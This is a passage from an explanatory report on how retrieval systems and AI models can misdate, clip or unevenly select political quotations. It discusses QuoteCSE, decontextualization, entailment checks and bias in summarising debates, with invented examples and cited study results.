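In the earlier invented example, the transport minister promised on 3 June that nobody would close the old bridge "this year". Suppose a newspaper reports the promise the next day and repeats it in a profile the following January, just after she has announced that the bridge will close. To interpret "this year", an assistant needs to know the day she spoke, but the most prominent date in the profile is its publication date.

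Retrieval can easily mix these remarks up. Search systems often rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, and the old promise and the new announcement both match "Will the bridge close?" Preferring recent pages may make this worse, because the old promise appears in a new profile. The model could then report that the minister is contradicting herself, or merge the two statements into one.

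Developers can reduce this risk by storing both dates with every passage.

| Passage | Day of speaking | Day of publication |
|---|---|---|
| News report of the promise | 3 June | 4 June |
| Announcement that the bridge will close | 10 January | 11 January |
| Profile repeating the promise | 3 June | 12 January |

If the system sorts by the day of speaking, the announcement comes first. It can also detect that the other two passages contain the same remark, and write that the minister ruled out closure in June but announced it in January.

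Finding the day someone spoke often takes some work. An article may say only "on Tuesday", so software has to calculate the date from the publication date. If the article gives no day, the field for the speaking date should stay empty, and the assistant can write "in an article published in January". Copying the publication date into that field would present it as the day the person spoke. Storing both dates can't help the assistant find a later announcement that isn't in the collection.

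This is a design argument rather than a test result. The nearest experiment is *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025), which matches quotations from the US Congressional Record to the moment in a recording when they were spoken. The Record is lightly edited, so its wording often differs from an automatic transcript of the audio. McCammon used ordinary text matching to find a likely stretch of the transcript, then had a language model choose the exact sentences. This was 4 to 50 percentage points more accurate than having the model search the whole transcript.

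A quote's position in a recording doesn't always show when the words were spoken. McCammon notes that broadcast archives of Congress can include replays of earlier proceedings, so a system should also check the date in the Congressional Record.

### QuoteCSE and changed meanings

Song and colleagues, who built the dataset of contextomized headlines, also trained a system called QuoteCSE to detect them. It turns each quotation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Its training method, contrastive learning, moves the embeddings of matching quotations closer together and pushes the others apart.

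For the headline about avoiding unnecessary gatherings, the positive example, which should end up close to it, is the longer statement in the article. Another quotation from the same article, "Events have been canceled", could serve as a hard negative, because it concerns the same topic but means something else. Quotations from other articles are easier negatives. For each headline quotation h, training reduces this loss:

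loss = −log [e^(s(h, p)/τ) ÷ Σ (e^(s(h, pⱼ)/τ) + e^(s(h, nⱼ)/τ))]

Here s is the similarity between two embeddings, p is the headline's positive example, and the sum covers the positives and hard negatives of every article in the batch. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the headline quotation is much closer to its positive example than to any other example in the sum.

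Software labelled these training pairs by choosing the most similar quotation in each article as the positive. The researchers dropped articles where even that quotation was not similar enough, because the headline might be distorted. That left 69,020 articles for training. They then trained a small classifier on the hand-labelled headlines to decide whether a quotation's meaning had changed.

| Method | F1 for detecting contextomized headlines |
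|---|---|
| QuoteCSE | 0.77 |
| BERT, an older language model, trained directly on the labelled headlines | 0.754 |
| QuoteCSE with each headline quotation as its own positive | 0.70 |
| QuoteCSE without hard negatives | 0.674 |

Hard negatives clearly helped, but QuoteCSE's lead over BERT is small. About half of the labelled headlines are contextomized, so a program that flagged every headline would score about 0.67.

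QuoteCSE tended to raise false alarms when a headline combined two real quotations. In one article, someone compared life in Sapporo to prison and separately complained about the food, and the headline joined the two remarks. The labellers accepted the headline, but a political editor might want such headlines flagged.

The researchers tested QuoteCSE only on Korean headlines. Developers could use the same method to compare an assistant's quotations with transcripts, and it might catch altered ones such as the expert's warning about Greece. But it would not flag Trudeau's "you're a very smart guy", because the closest match in his speech is the same phrase.

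### Rewriting a passage so that it stands alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a passage so that readers can understand it without the surrounding text. Suppose a reporter asks the education minister on 5 May whether she will close village schools this year, and she replies, "No, we won't do that." The rewritten version might be "The education minister said on 5 May that the government would not close village schools this year." A search for "village schools" can find this version but could miss her original reply, which doesn't mention them.

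The rewritten version must never appear in quotation marks, because she didn't say it. A system should store it beside her exact words and quote only from those. Rewriting can also settle a question that the speaker left open. She said earlier that she knew what village schools cost and what they were worth, and a model might rewrite that as a clear statement for or against them.

*Bridging Context Gaps* (Mohanty, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar method, in which a model adds background to an excerpt. The study used 90 excerpts from recorded community discussions about subjects such as housing and public health. When GPT-4o supplied context, readers' average rating of how easy the excerpts were to understand rose from 3.43 to 4.13 on a five-point scale.

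The model was good at finding speakers' names, with an F1 score of 0.93, but worse at finding the question or comment that had prompted the remark. It scored 0.74 on that when it could choose what to include, and 0.52 when told to focus on details such as the speaker's background and motives. In a political interview, software can copy the question directly from the transcript, so a model doesn't need to find it.

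### Testing an excerpt against the full passage

An entailment test can catch some misleading excerpts that are word-for-word accurate. The system lists what a reader would probably conclude from the excerpt, then checks whether each conclusion is supported by the excerpt and by the full passage. If the excerpt supports a conclusion that the passage doesn't, the cut has changed the meaning.

In an invented example, a reporter asks the finance minister whether taxes will rise. She answers, "If the court strikes down the fuel levy, we'll have to raise income tax next year. I expect us to win." An assistant quotes only "we'll have to raise income tax next year".

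| What a reader might conclude | Short excerpt | Whole first sentence | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax will have to rise next year | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| The warning depends on a court case | Not supported | Supported | Supported |
| The minister expects to lose in court | Not supported | Not supported | Contradicted |

The first row shows the problem with the short excerpt, which quoting the whole first sentence fixes. The problem in the third row is harder to catch. The minister doesn't say in the first sentence that she expects to lose, so quoting it passes the basic test, but some readers will assume that a minister who talks about raising taxes thinks she may have to. A stricter test would also flag any likely conclusion that the full passage contradicts. The assistant could then add that she expects to win.

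The test works only if the system comes up with the right conclusions and is given enough of the passage. For Frederick Price's line about his mansion, it would need the part of the sermon where he starts speaking as somebody else.

Choosing the surrounding text by similarity risks leaving out relevant context. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* describes a method for scientific papers that cuts the text into chunks and gives the model the three most similar to the citing sentence. If this method were used to check a quote about tax from a long interview, it might leave out "I expect us to win" because that sentence doesn't mention tax. A context test should include the question and the whole answer, in order.

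No one seems to have evaluated the two-step test on political quotations, so the best evidence comes from related tasks. *RCMN* (2026) collects 2,216 public claims from 2019 to 2025, 44% of them from politicians and candidates. It concludes that checking whether a claim is true isn't enough to show whether it misleads. But the collection is of little use for measuring false alarms, because only 63 of its examples are not misleading and a program that flagged everything would be right 97% of the time.

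*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) argues that models need curated context even when they can reason and search the web, which supports giving them the transcript directly. Its rating scale uses "half true" for claims that leave out important details or take things out of context, so a correct rating doesn't show that the model noticed the missing context.

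### How much context is enough, and who decides

A reasonable minimum of context to keep with a quote is the question the speaker was answering, any condition or negation, and any sign that the speaker is joking or speaking for someone else. The system could then add sentences until another one would not change which claims the excerpt supports. For the finance minister's quote, it would stop after "I expect us to win".

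Too much context can make an answer harder to read. When Mohanty and colleagues compared three models, Llama 3.1 averaged 538 words of context, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus averaged fewer than 300. Readers found Llama's versions the least readable, though the models may also have differed in how well they wrote.

Developers often decide how much context an excerpt gets when they choose the length of retrieved passages, perhaps without realising that this is an editorial decision. The decision can favour one side, since added context also made readers agree more with the speaker in Mohanty and colleagues' study, raising the average rating from 3.57 to about 4. If an assistant gives one politician's reasons but only a bare excerpt from an opponent, it could influence readers without misquoting anyone. It should apply the same rule about context to both and link to the full passages.

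Summaries can also be uneven in whom and what they include. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Most of the models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully. They mainly left out more of what other parties had said, rather than inventing positions for them. The analysis adjusted for when people spoke but apparently not for the length or clarity of their speeches, which may explain part of the difference.

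Speakers in the middle of a debate tended to get less accurate coverage, and telling the models to give everyone equal attention made no significant difference. Summarising each speech separately under fixed headings, with two or three quotations, and then combining the results by theme worked better. This reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models but didn't remove the differences between parties. The two Claude models and GPT-5 covered the opening speakers slightly less accurately with this method.

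These results concern summaries, but an assistant makes a similar choice when it picks a debate's "key quotes". Developers could test for bias by swapping the party labels on the same speeches and asking for quotations again. If the model repeatedly switches from a politician's most careful sentence to the clumsiest one, the label is probably influencing the choice.
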